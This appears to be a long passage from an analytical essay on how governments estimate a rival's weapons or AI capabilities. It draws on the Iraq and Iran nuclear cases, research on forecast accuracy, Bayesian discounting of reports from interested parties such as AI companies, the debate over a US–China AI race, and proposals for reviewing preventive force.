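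The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors monitor civilian nuclear programmes, had the best evidence about the uranium. In May it reported that Iran had about 409 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, not far below weapons grade. Enriched further, that would be enough for roughly nine bombs. On 12 June the IAEA's board declared that Iran was breaking its obligations to inspectors. A few days later the agency's director, Rafael Grossi, said inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon.

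These statements differ partly because the speakers were timing different things. Iran could probably have enriched enough uranium for one bomb within weeks. Making a crude device would have taken longer, perhaps months, and fitting a reliable warhead to a missile might have taken a year or more. All these times start from a decision to build a bomb. The speakers mainly disagreed about whether Iran had made that decision or would make it soon, and there was little public evidence about that. Analysts had the same problem with Iraq in 1997, when they knew how long it would need but not whether it had started.

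The attacks did not settle the question. By the end of 2025 Israel had pointed to secret work by Iranian scientists on parts of a weapon, but it had not published evidence of an order to build one. American officials disagreed about the damage. An early military intelligence assessment found a delay of only months, while the CIA's director said that Iran would need years to rebuild key sites. The IAEA later calculated that Iran had about 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent on the day Israel attacked. Iran then restricted inspections, and at the end of the year the agency still could not verify where that uranium was.

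Nobody can know what Iran would have done if Israel had waited, so supporters of the attack can always say that it worked, and critics can always say that there was nothing to prevent. Reichberg and Syse (2025) argue in *Preventive war is wrong* that the estimates could not have justified the attack in any case. Like Grotius, they hold that the mere possibility of a future attack gives no right to strike, and they call Israel's case an "elaborate series" of what-ifs.

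### How analysts go wrong

In several of these cases, analysts assumed that the rival reasoned as they would have done. American analysts would not have used an enrichment method that their own country had abandoned, so they did not look for it in Iraq. In 2002 it seemed obvious that a leader with no forbidden weapons would prove it to avoid an invasion. But Saddam also feared Iran and wanted its leaders to think he might still have such weapons, so the uncertainty that American analysts took as a sign of guilt was partly deliberate. A rival's AI programme could easily be misread in the same way. The rival's leaders might boast about superintelligence to impress investors or a third country, or hide a weak programme out of embarrassment.

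Another mistake is to treat missing evidence as evidence of concealment. In the 2002 estimate, the agencies stated with high confidence that they were not detecting parts of Iraq's weapons programmes. When Iraq said the aluminium tubes were for rockets, some analysts called this a cover story. They had built a theory that almost nothing could disprove, as WMD Commission members observed, and had shifted the burden of proof to people who thought Iraq had no weapons. The analysts asked whether Iraq could use the tubes in centrifuges, when they should have asked whether Iraq was more likely to buy such tubes for centrifuges than for rockets. The State Department's analysts came closer to this question when they noticed that Iraq had made unusually little effort to hide the purchases, which would be strange if the tubes were for a secret bomb.

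Jervis wonders why neither British nor American agencies changed their estimates in the last month before the war, when Saddam finally cooperated and inspectors still found no weapons programmes. How far should the estimates have moved? Suppose analysts began with a credence of 0.90 that Iraq had such programmes, and inspectors had an even chance of finding them if they existed. If they found nothing, the credence should have fallen to

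(0.90 × 0.50) / (0.90 × 0.50 + 0.10) ≈ 0.82.

On these figures, a fair analyst would still have thought Iraq was probably guilty, but she would have been less sure than before. She would also have had good reason to let the inspections continue, since another month like that one would have lowered her estimate to about 0.69. Jervis doubts that any number of inspections could have proved that Iraq had disarmed, but a government can notice that the case against a rival is getting weaker even without proof of innocence.

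Analysts may also count one source several times. The President's Daily Brief, a set of short intelligence articles that the American president receives each morning, covered Iraq's weapons repeatedly. The commission found that this repetition gave an impression of growing confirmation even when all the articles relied on one source. In the AI example, three positive inquiries would justify a credence of 0.98 if they were independent, but only 0.39 if they all relied on one informant. The simplest protection is to check where each report comes from before counting it, and to recall every report that used a source who turns out to be lying. In 2002, the American agencies had no general rule requiring such recalls.

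Finally, analysts overcorrect. Those who had missed Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991 resolved not to be fooled again, and by 2002 they were taking signs of innocence as signs of deception. India is another example. Alexander Bollfrass's *Separating isotope facts from fallacies* compares American, British and West German estimates of the Indian and Argentine nuclear programmes. In 1969 British analysts promised six months' warning of an ordinary Indian nuclear test, though they said India could prepare a mere demonstration quickly and in secret. Neither British nor American intelligence gave any warning before India exploded a device in May 1974. By October American analysts considered it more likely than not that India would build nuclear weapons, and thought it might already have begun, but India did not decide on an arsenal until 1989.

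Inquiries can encourage this swing because they usually examine one kind of mistake at a time, so analysts learn to fear staying silent after a missed threat and to fear raising the alarm after a false one. Jervis's book *Why Intelligence Fails* (2011) pairs the claim about Iraq's weapons with the belief in 1978 that the Shah of Iran was secure, shortly before a revolution overthrew him. Making analysts more suspicious might have helped in 1978 but would have made things worse in 2002. A clearer account of how little they knew could have helped in both cases.

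### How often intelligence forecasts are right

Seven famous cases can show how estimates fail, but not how often. People remember them because most went badly wrong. A correct estimate rarely leads to a public inquiry, and Jervis adds that inquiries judge methods partly by results. If Saddam had been running active weapons programmes, he writes, few people would have noticed that the agencies were too certain or had trusted weak sources. A good warning can also look like a mistake afterwards if the rival learns of it and changes its plans.

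Measuring how often estimates are wrong requires collecting ordinary estimates as well as notorious ones. Bollfrass did this for Cold War nuclear programmes, using archives and documents that he asked governments to declassify. He reports in Good Authority that American and British estimates were correct well over 90 per cent of the time, while continental European ones were wrong about half the time. He considers the overestimate of Iraq in 2002 a major exception, because underestimates of a country's progress had been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s.

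Other researchers have reached different conclusions. *Misunderestimation* (2006) reports that the United States overestimated some programmes and underestimated others, and Bollfrass himself notes that earlier studies found American forecasts generally overestimated. Part of the disagreement may come from what each study counts, since analysts can overestimate how many countries will seek nuclear weapons while underestimating how fast the serious ones are progressing.

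Even a record of over 90 per cent would not mean that more than 90 per cent of *alarms* are true. Most estimates of most countries are reassuring, and most of those are easy to get right. Imagine a thousand estimates with these results:

- Analysts give a reassuring estimate in 990 cases. They are right in 940 and miss a threat in 50.
- They raise an alarm in 10 cases. They are right in 5 and wrong in 5.

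These analysts are right 94.5 per cent of the time and underestimate ten times as often as they overestimate, which fits both of Bollfrass's figures, but half their alarms are false. A government deciding whether to declare an emergency is responding to an alarm, so it needs to know how often alarms are false rather than how often analysts are right overall. Dipert's test of whether similar judgments have usually been right has the same weakness as the overall accuracy rate unless it counts only similar alarms.

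The most detailed figures come from *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014), which examined 1,514 forecasts that a Canadian government unit made between 2005 and 2011. The unit's analysts gave each forecast a numerical probability, such as a one in ten chance that either of two countries would decide to start an offensive war in the next six months. Experts then checked what had happened. If a probability above 0.5 counts as a prediction that the event will happen, the analysts were right 94 per cent of the time.

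Mandel and Barnes also used the *Brier score*, which measures how close the stated probabilities were to the outcomes, not just whether they were on the right side of 0.5. It is the average squared difference between each probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. The analysts scored 0.074. A forecaster who knew only how often such events happened, and gave every event that probability, would have scored 0.240.

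The analysts were, if anything, underconfident, in that events they called very likely happened more often than they predicted and events they called unlikely happened less often. The underconfidence was greater for difficult questions and for those that mattered most to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes moved the forecasts towards 0 or 1, so that 0.75 became 0.90 and 0.90 became 1. This cut the average gap between the stated probabilities and the actual frequencies from about 13 percentage points to less than 5.

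It would be reckless to do the same with warnings about a rival's AI. The Canadian forecasts looked no more than about a year ahead, and a score of 0.240 for the uninformed forecaster implies that the events happened either about 40 or about 60 per cent of the time, whereas a decisive AI capability would be a first. The researchers also left out about a fifth of the numerical forecasts because it was unclear whether the event had happened, although the results stayed good when they included those forecasts with rough scores. "The rival is close to a decisive capability" could be just as hard to score. The psychologists Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, welcome the Canadian study but worry about comparing its results with those of earlier studies, in which political experts did much worse on other questions.

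Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, write that most intelligence organizations do not track how accurate their forecasts are, and so don't know what biases they have. They could start tracking accuracy at little cost. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* draws on a two-year tournament in which 743 people made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 world events. Some people were consistently better than others, and forecasters tended to do better if they were open-minded, had training in probability, and worked in teams that discussed their reasons. An agency could use such results to choose and train the people who assess a rival's AI. It could also score them on short-term questions, such as when a particular data centre will open, long before it has to rely on them in a crisis.

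Such scores would mostly measure judgment about link (a). Bollfrass found that analysts usually described India's and Argentina's existing capabilities correctly but had far more trouble with intentions, and that more information about intentions did not reliably make their assessments more accurate. Argentina behaved almost exactly like a country seeking a bomb. It built a secret enrichment plant, refused to sign the main treaties against nuclear weapons and misled an American official who came to look. Yet it probably never meant to build a bomb, and seems to have wanted technological independence and national prestige.

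His wider study also found that estimates were less accurate when a programme was large and complex, had civilian uses, or relied heavily on imports. They were more accurate when international inspectors were present. China's AI industry is large, complex and mostly civilian, it depends on foreign chips, and no inspectors visit it. If AI resembles nuclear technology in these respects, officials' estimates of a rival's AI are likely to be less accurate than the record of well over 90 per cent.

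## Discounting reports from people who gain from alarm

Officials get some of their evidence about how close a rival is in AI from companies, agencies, politicians and investors, many of whom gain if the government is alarmed. *Threat inflation* means presenting a danger as greater or more certain than the evidence supports. People who inflate a threat may believe everything they say.

Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, gives four signs that distinguish it from ordinary caution, any one of which is enough:

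- The claims go beyond what disinterested experts would find plausible.
- The speaker reports the worst case on one question after another, although the questions have little to do with each other.
- The speaker is stricter with reassuring evidence than with alarming evidence.
- The argument is circular. Before the Iraq war, American officials cited Saddam Hussein's hostile intentions as evidence of his weapons, and the weapons as evidence of his intentions.

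Reporting worst cases is probably the easiest of these habits for an outsider to notice. Honest mistakes about unrelated questions should make some figures too high and others too low, so a report that always picks the most alarming figure is suspicious even if each figure is defensible. In the running example, slightly higher figures for each link more than doubled the credence in the threat.

### Why public debate did not correct the case against Iraq

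Many political scientists expect democracies to catch this kind of exaggeration, because opposition parties, journalists and experts can challenge the government. They call this the marketplace of ideas. Kaufmann tried to explain why it failed before the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

One reason was that the White House controlled the secret information. Shortly before Congress voted on the war in October 2002, the administration released part of the intelligence agencies' joint estimate but kept forty caveats and dissents secret until the following July. Officials also quoted Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes until he defected in 1995, on how Iraq had lied to inspectors. They did not release his statement that Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons after the 1991 war. So the public could have been misled even if every quotation it heard from Kamel was accurate.

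The president's authority also gave his claims more weight than those of outside critics, regardless of the evidence. When international inspectors found no active nuclear programme, Vice President Cheney replied that their agency had consistently underestimated Iraq or missed what it was doing. In a December 2002 poll, 52 per cent of Americans said they would trust the administration over the inspectors, and 36 per cent said the opposite.

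Independent scrutiny was weak because many Democrats feared looking soft on national security and reporters had few prominent opponents to quote. Kaufmann cites a study of two weeks of network television news in early 2003, in which more than half of the 393 people quoted about Iraq were American officials and only 4 per cent were Americans who expressed any doubt about the policy.

Kaufmann adds that Americans had debated for years whether Iraq could be kept from attacking its neighbours, and most experts thought it could. In 2002 the administration asked instead whether Saddam might attack the United States directly. Few voters had a settled opinion about that, and supporters of containment could no longer rely on their old arguments.

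He overstates his case when he writes that the errors did not come from mistakes by the intelligence agencies. The commission that later investigated the agencies found many such mistakes. But he documents well how officials make a bad estimate worse when they remove its caveats.

In *Selling the Market Short?* (2005), Krebs and Kaufmann disagreed about the main reason opposition to the Iraq War failed. The political scientist Ronald Krebs, in passages quoted in Duck of Minerva's *Was effective opposition to the Iraq War impossible?* (2005), argues that the attacks of September 11 mattered far more than the powers of the presidency. Kaufmann had listed the attacks as one factor but was unsure whether the administration had needed them. Krebs thinks they made Americans consider what was possible rather than what was probable, so opponents could no longer win by arguing that Iraq probably had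 no nuclear programme. Most Democrats who might have made that argument kept quiet or supported the war.

Daniel Nexon, who wrote the Duck of Minerva post, finds much of this persuasive but warns that it can become circular. The opposition's failure doesn't prove that no opposition could have succeeded. *Militarized Patriotism* (2007) argues that neither executive power nor public fear explains what happened.

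The dispute matters for AI because the explanations suggest different remedies. If secrecy was the main problem, a government could do a lot of good by publishing the dissents along with the estimate. If fear was the main problem, publishing them would help much less after, say, a cyberattack people blamed on a rival's AI.

Officials have less control over information about AI than they had over information about Iraq, and companies have more. Anyone can test a published Chinese model, and American developers know more about their own systems than any government agency does.

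### How far an interested report should move a belief

Officials can discount an interested report by asking how probable it would be if the claim were false. Suppose, as before, that their credence is 0.10 that the rival has a secret AI programme well ahead of anything it has published. A company that wants government contracts now tells them that the programme exists. From its past conduct, they think the company would raise the alarm 90 per cent of the time if there were a programme, and 60 per cent of the time if there weren't. Imagine a thousand governments in this position:

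- For 100 of them the programme is real, and the company raises the alarm in 90 cases.
- For the other 900 there is no programme, and the company raises the alarm in 540 cases.

Of the 630 governments that hear an alarm, 90 face a real programme, so their credence that the programme is real should rise only to 90/630, or about 0.14. The likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.60, or 1.5, because governments hear an alarm 90% of the time when there is a real programme and 60% of the time when there isn't.

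A more careful source might raise the alarm 70 per cent of the time if the programme were real and 10 per cent of the time if it weren't. It would miss more real programmes than the company would, but its alarms would be much stronger evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 7. One alarm would raise the credence to 70/160, or about 0.44.

The table adds a reluctant source, such as a chip seller that would lose a large customer if the government took fright.

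| Source | Alarm if the programme is real | Alarm if it is not | Credence after an alarm | Credence after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company that gains from alarm | 90% | 60% | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Careful source | 70% | 10% | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| Seller that loses from alarm | 20% | 2% | 0.53 | 0.08 |

The seller rarely raises the alarm, even when it should, so officials should take its warnings very seriously. They should also notice when a company that usually warns them says nothing, because its silence is stronger evidence against a threat than the seller's silence is.

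Which source raises the alarm can change the decision. An alarm from the company raises the credence in the whole threat from 0.075 to about 0.08, still below the 0.10 at which the dangerous attack breaks even. An alarm from the careful source raises it to about 0.12, above that level. A fixed threshold of 0.5 would forbid the attack in both cases.

Officials can't know these rates exactly, but they can look at the speaker's past claims. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* cites a New Yorker report that in 2017 Sam Altman, now the head of OpenAI, told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". A single case is not enough to estimate a rate, but an agency that kept a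 list of such warnings could eventually estimate one.

They can also check whether the speaker would give the same warning whatever the rival was doing. When the Trump administration was preparing its AI Action Plan in 2025, OpenAI submitted comments that mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every policy proposal, from building data centres to loosening copyright rules. The company would probably have done so whether China was two months behind or two years, so the likelihood ratio for its warning is close to 1.

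### Reports that share one origin

Two independent alarms, each from a source as careful as the one above, would raise the credence from 0.10 to about 0.84. If both alarms relied on the same informant, they would count as one and raise it only to 0.44, because the second would have come whether or not the informant was right.

The origin of a report can be hard to see. President Bush said in his January 2003 State of the Union address that, according to the British government, Iraq had sought uranium in Africa. Kaufmann recounts that a White House official had first asked the CIA to validate the story. The CIA's expert told him that it was not credible and that the agency had said so to the British. The two men then agreed that the British had once reported it. A listener could easily have thought that both governments vouched for the story, although the CIA had rejected it.

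Sources can also make the same mistake without copying one another. Two companies that both want lighter regulation may examine different evidence and still exaggerate in the same direction. The second company's alarm then adds some evidence, but less than it would if the two had different interests.

Reassuring reports also need discounting when they share a source. Transformer's article, which doubts that China is racing, draws heavily on a paper its author wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites the same paper and quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion. An official who counted these as three separate findings would be too confident that there was no race.

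### Who gains from what

Most people who speak about a rival's AI could gain from alarm in some circumstances and from reassurance in others.

| Speaker | Possible gain if the rival looks dangerous | Possible gain if the rival looks weak or harmless |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Subsidies, military contracts, lighter rules, limits on foreign competitors | Customers and investors who think the company is far ahead |
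| Chip sellers | More government spending on data centres | Permission to sell to the rival |
| Government agencies | Larger budgets | Credit for holding the rival back |
| Politicians | An issue that opponents find hard to resist | Credit for keeping the country ahead |
| The rival | Prestige and investment, if it boasts | Less sabotage and fewer export controls, if it conceals its progress |

The day after attending President Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that America must win "the AI War". The advertisement linked to a letter warning of China's surging abilities and offering a five-point plan. According to Transformer, Scale had received a $249 million deal from the Department of Defense in 2022. Wang had also told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the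 United States on AI.

Wang helped write *Superintelligence Strategy*, as did Eric Schmidt, who chaired a national commission that in 2021 urged a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending. Their paper deserves the same discount as other warnings from people who gain from alarm. However, it opposes a Manhattan Project for AI, which military contractors might have welcomed, so there is some reason to think it was not just a request for money.

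Developers have often cited competition with China to argue against regulation. *Against racing to AGI* notes that OpenAI and other companies say rules on copyrighted material would hurt America in the race. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down", and senators from both parties spoke of beating China. In August 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund that raised more than $100 million. It opposes policies that it says would let China gain "global AI superiority". A year later, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

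Companies can cite the same rival to support opposite policies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued for tighter limits on selling chips to China, saying China could overtake America if it built powerful AI first. Nvidia, which sells the chips, calls the limits misguided and says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Each company recommends a policy that would probably help its business. This doesn't show which of them is right, but it is a reason to give little weight to either company's support for its policy.

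A chip seller gains if officials think a rival's AI is harmless, since they may then allow more sales. It can also gain by praising the rival's own chipmakers, because export limits seem pointless if the rival can make good chips itself. Officials should therefore work out what the seller wants a particular statement to achieve before deciding which way to discount it.

The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, while defence companies and commissions warned about China. Both the warnings and the increase may have been justified, but the department had no financial reason to dispute the warnings. Officials have also used the race to justify spending on energy. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race?* plays a clip in which Interior Secretary Doug Burgum says that America "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race".

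In the same programme, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says that China is "trailing substantially". A government can find both messages useful, because the danger justifies its policy and the lead shows that the policy works. Trump has also said that whoever wins AI wins, while insisting that America is ahead of everyone.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* warned in 2024 that the free world's survival was at stake and called for a trillion-dollar expansion of computing and energy. Shortly afterwards he started a fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres and now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion. The fund gives him a financial reason to keep raising the alarm, but it also suggests that he believed what he wrote, since he would lose money if he were wrong.

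Alarm has more well-funded supporters than doubt. According to a Cato Institute chapter on threat inflation, this is because a few organized groups get the benefits of ambitious foreign policies, while everybody else shares the costs. A contractor may gain millions from a new programme that costs each taxpayer a few dollars, so the contractor has a much stronger reason to hire lobbyists. Officials therefore learn little from how many people are warning them.

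Sceptics have interests too. Researchers who want America and China to cooperate on safety would find that easier if China looked less threatening. Transformer says its main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation focused on global catastrophic risks. Under its former name, the foundation gave OpenAI $30 million, and it has close links with Anthropic.

### Statements against the speaker's interest

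Amodei's September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. The news agency ANI reported that Altman agreed developers needed to pace themselves and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Anthropic and OpenAI earn their money from increasingly capable models, so a slowdown could cost them a great deal. Their warnings are therefore better evidence of real concern than a request for a subsidy would be.

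Still, the calls to slow down were not entirely against the developers' interest. An agreement might protect the companies already in front, and a developer that calls its product dangerously powerful also promotes it. The calls concern the dangers of advanced AI in general and contain little evidence about China's progress. If anything, they count slightly against the most urgent version of link (a), that the rival will have the system within a year, because a developer that believed China was months from a decisive system would be less willing to slow down.

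A rival's admission of weakness needs similar care. At a debate reported by IT Brief New Zealand, Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund quoted the head of DeepSeek as saying that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Companies don't usually advertise their weaknesses, but one that wanted the bans lifted, or wanted its government to help it find chips, might say the same thing even if it was managing fairly well. Analysts could check the statement against how many chips the company seems to have.

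### Is China racing to superintelligence?

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that the story of a race between America and China for global dominance through AI began as a fiction and in important respects remains one. In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he writes that the stronger versions of the story come almost entirely from the West and don't match how China develops or describes its AI. Many people who promote the story stand to benefit from it through investments or looser rules. He says the real race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) is mostly among American companies.

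Transformer gives evidence for this view. China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive plan for the technology, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence and is mainly about using AI throughout the economy and coping with an ageing population. China's top economic planning body has compared AI to steam power and electricity, which many countries could use at once, rather than to a weapon that only one country might have. The government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a crash programme would probably require. The AI company Zhipu has raised about $2 billion, whereas Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

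*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* reaches a similar conclusion, partly because it finds no sign yet of the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. It adds that America's repeated loosening of its limits on chip sales suggests its government isn't consistently racing either.

The best answer to Ó hÉigeartaigh is that a country can reach a decisive capability without racing for it. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* finds that Chinese laboratories see AGI as one long-term goal among several and define it as AI "smart enough to do human work". That modest-sounding definition covers hacking, designing weapons and doing AI research. A system that could do all of these might be decisive even if its developers intended it for factories.

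China's aims may also be changing. Its latest Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, says the country will "explore development paths" for AGI. Qian's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, subtitled "Without looking like it", quotes similar wording from a Chinese policy text that also encourages AI agents and robotics. Asia Society reports that DeepSeek is now partly state-owned and that its value depends partly on the expectation of state support. DeepSeek thinks AGI requires models that handle images and sound as well as text, and is working on them.

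"Explore" is a cautious word, and a state can own part of a company without directing its research. The new evidence makes it harder to say that Chinese leaders have no interest in AGI, but it doesn't show that they are hurrying to build it before America does. The term "AGI" is also vague. In *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, Qian advises anyone asking about China's plans to say what they mean by AGI and whom they mean by China.

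ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* presents an imaginary debate between a believer in the race and a sceptic, who argue separately about whether Chinese policymakers are committed to AGI, whether the leading laboratories think it is near, and whether investors are funding it. The answers can differ from group to group. The heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, have said they are pursuing AGI, even though the government's main plan has a different focus.

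Public plans that don't mention dominance are weaker evidence against the race story than the absence of a project that gathers most of the country's advanced chips. A government seeking dominance would leave that goal out of its public plans, but such a project would be hard to hide.

Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument therefore seems right about the strongest version of the claim, that China's government is already racing to superintelligence to dominate the world. Officials who raised their figures for the rival's schedule or intentions because "everyone knows" about the race should lower them again. Officials who based their schedule figure on chips and tested models don't have to, since his argument doesn't dispute that evidence.

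As with the missile gap, though, belief in the story could make it true by prompting an American crash programme that led China to start one too.

### When the interested speaker is right

A claim can be true even if the person making it has a motive for making it. The refugee scientists who warned of a German bomb had strong personal reasons to want Hitler defeated, but they also knew more nuclear physics than the officials they warned. People who know a subject well often make their living from it, so a government that ignored everyone with a stake in AI would lose the advice of most experts.

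The likelihood ratio accounts for a company's incentive to raise alarm. If the company would be equally likely to raise it whether or not the threat was real, the ratio is 1 and the alarm should leave officials' credence unchanged. The alarm should lower their credence only if the company would be less likely to raise it when the threat was real. OpenAI profits from saying that China is close, but an official who concludes from this that China can't be close makes as bad a mistake as one who believes OpenAI without asking for evidence.

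Officials should also separate a speaker's word from evidence they can check. If a contractor says a rival is building a huge data centre and gives its location, the government can photograph the site. It can then judge whether the building exists with little regard to the contractor's motive. Officials can also check Wang's claim about Chinese spending, though they would first have to find out which budgets and years he was comparing.

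A speaker can still mislead officials by choosing which true facts to show them, as the White House did with Kamel. After checking what a lobbyist has given them, officials should ask what else the lobbyist would know and look for it themselves. For example, a company that reports the rival's new data centres may also know how many of them are empty for lack of chips.

Officials should discount for each bias only once. In the example, the 60 per cent rate of false alarms already reflects the company's wish for contracts, and the credence after its alarm is 0.14. If a minister then halves this figure because the company is biased, she ends up at 0.07, and the warning has made her less worried than she was at 0.10.

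The same mistake is harder to notice if it happens earlier. An analyst might lower his starting credence from 0.10 to 0.05 because companies have exaggerated such threats before, and then use the 60 per cent rate for the same reason. The company's alarm would then raise his credence only to about 0.07, half the correct figure. Two offices can also make this mistake between them. If an intelligence agency has already discounted a company's claim, and the minister's staff discount it again without knowing this, a real warning could look like gossip to the minister. The agency should therefore pass on the original claim, its source's interest, and its own estimate of how often that source raises false alarms.

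## Who should check the judgment, and when it should lapse

Even officials who correctly discount reports from people with a stake in the outcome have a stake of their own. Declaring an emergency gives their government new powers, and withdrawing the declaration means admitting that it spent money or hurt people for nothing. The officials who declared the emergency are therefore badly placed to judge alone whether the evidence was good enough, or still is. A passage on self-defence quoted in the legal magazine JUSTICE contains a sensible division of responsibility. The state that feels threatened must first decide whether to act, but an impartial body should ultimately decide whether it acted lawfully.

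In an AI emergency, the best evidence may come from an agent in the rival's laboratory, who could die if too many people read the report, and the chance to act may pass within weeks. Lack of time is a weak excuse for skipping a check on the most harmful measures, because the more harm a measure would do, the longer it is worth waiting for a check. Secrecy is the harder problem, because reviewers who can't see the evidence can judge little except whether the government sounds sincere.

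### Asking allies

Dipert doesn't think a just war needs the approval of the UN Security Council, whose members would themselves need moral principles to decide how to vote. But he thinks that if a government can't persuade many like-minded countries, preferably ones with their own intelligence services, that its facts are right or that the principle it relies on is sound, this is strong evidence that it hasn't met the standard for striking first.

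He tries the test on Iraq in 2003. Opposition from France, Russia and especially Germany and Mexico counted against the American case, but he thinks support from Britain, Italy, Spain and Poland was probably enough. Brookings' *Preventive War, a Useful Tool* proposes a similar test but reaches a different verdict. It argues that a state should hesitate if it can't convince most of its democratic peers, and calls Iraq "a case in point". A government that wants to use the test honestly should therefore decide in advance which countries to ask and how many refusals would stop it.

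How much a refusal should matter depends on the ally. In the running example, one positive inquiry raised officials' credence in the threat to an illustrative 0.39. Suppose they now show their evidence to one of three allies. The first has good intelligence of its own and no strong interest either way. The second sells a great deal to the rival, and the third knows only what the officials tell it.

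| Ally | Refuses if the threat is real | Refuses if it is not | Credence after refusal | Credence after agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has its own intelligence | 20% | 70% | 0.16 | 0.63 |
| Sells a lot to the rival | 60% | 75% | 0.34 | 0.51 |
| Relies on what it is told | 10% | 15% | 0.30 | 0.41 |

A refusal from the first ally would leave the credence above 0.10, the break-even point for the dangerous attack. A second refusal, from an equally good and independent ally, would lower it to 0.05. Agreement from the third ally adds almost no evidence, however widely the government publicizes it.

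Allies also share sources. Curveball, the informant who made up the story of Iraq's mobile laboratories, spoke to German intelligence, which passed his reports to the Americans. A German endorsement of the claim would have added no independent evidence. But an ally that controls a source may also know his faults, and German officials had doubts about Curveball.

An ally may refuse to back a measure for reasons other than the facts. Several governments that opposed invading Iraq also suspected that it had kept some forbidden weapons. They thought war was the wrong response, so their opposition was better evidence that the war was a mistake than that Iraq had no such weapons. Officials could avoid this confusion by asking allies to assess each part of the claim separately, and then asking what they think of the measure. Some allies can check part of a claim about AI themselves. Britain's AI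 Security Institute, for example, already tests Chinese models.

### Review before and after an attack

Dipert's test leaves the state to judge what its allies' reactions mean. Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane want something more formal. In *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), they argue that preventive war is justifiable only within an institution that holds both its supporters and its opponents to account. Their scheme would work roughly as follows:

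1. The state makes a contract with a diverse group of other states and presents its evidence to the Security Council.
2. It agrees in advance to let an impartial body investigate after the war.
3. The investigators compare what each side said beforehand with what they find, and judge whether the force was proportionate.
4. Penalties fall on the state that attacked or on the states that opposed it, depending on the findings.

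If the Security Council blocks the proposal, the state can take its case to a coalition of democracies with similar procedures. If the investigators find that the attacker was right, it has performed a public service, and states that refused to help may have to pay for reconstruction or keep the peace afterwards. *Grasping neither war nor peace* (Banta, 2018) gives more detail about the penalties.

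The penalties for opponents are meant to correct an imbalance, since a state that wrongly blocks action usually faces no penalty unless it is also the victim. But investigators should punish a government for misstating its evidence, or for claiming 0.9 when its analysts had said 0.39, and not for every false alarm. At a credence of 0.39, even a government that reports its evidence honestly will be wrong 61 times in 100. Punishing every false alarm would therefore punish honest governments more often than not, and would give all governments a reason to hide what they found after the attack.

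In *Preventive Intervention After 9/11*, the philosopher Steven Lee doubts that any procedure could make preventive attacks acceptable. He argues that force is hardly ever a last resort against an attack expected at some indefinite time, because there is still room for negotiation, alliances or stronger deterrence. He adds that the target hasn't yet done anything that would make it liable to attack. The law can punish people for conspiracy or attempted murder before anyone is hurt, but only once they have taken some step towards the crime. Lee requires a similar step from a state before it can be attacked, and a committee's approval can't replace that step.

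He also thinks rules about force work best when they draw a bright line. "Do not strike first" does this, but adding "unless a review body accepts your evidence" makes the rule depend on judgments that are controversial and open to bias. In *A Moral Critique of the Cosmopolitan Institutional Proposal* (2005), he adds that the body reviewing the evidence beforehand would not be a court. It might slowly become one, but that gives no legal cover to a state that wants to attack now. He does not think Walzer's idea of supreme emergency can rescue the scheme, because Walzer uses it to excuse how a state fights, not its decision to start a war.

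Lee's point about liability seems the strongest, at least against bombing. The step he requires is something like an irreversible move towards an attack. Beginning to train the system doesn't seem to qualify, because a training run can stop at any time and may have peaceful uses. His point about bias is less decisive, because outside reviewers would at least have different biases from the state that wants to attack.

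Buchanan and Keohane answered Lee in *Justifying Preventive Force* (2005), where they still rest the justification on a proper institutional process. Banta reports David Luban's objection that the institutions for this don't exist and may not for a long time, and Richard Tuck's objection that a review body could bind powerful states only if it were close to a world government. Banta himself objects that the scheme neglects what happens after the war. He imagines the 2003 invasion of Iraq under its rules and concludes that they would not have done enough to limit the harm that followed.

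The scheme is especially ill-suited to a dispute between the United States and China. Both have a veto in the Security Council, and China would not regard a coalition of democracies as impartial. Keohane's *The Concept of Accountability in World Politics and the Use of Force* lists information and the ability to impose sanctions as requirements for holding a power to account. Few foreign bodies could obtain secret intelligence from either government, and fewer still could impose sanctions on it.

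Parts of the scheme could still apply to less drastic measures, most easily to a crash programme. The legislature controls the money, so it can demand the evidence, hear objections in closed session and refuse the next year's funds if the claim proves false. Most crash programmes take years, which leaves time for this.

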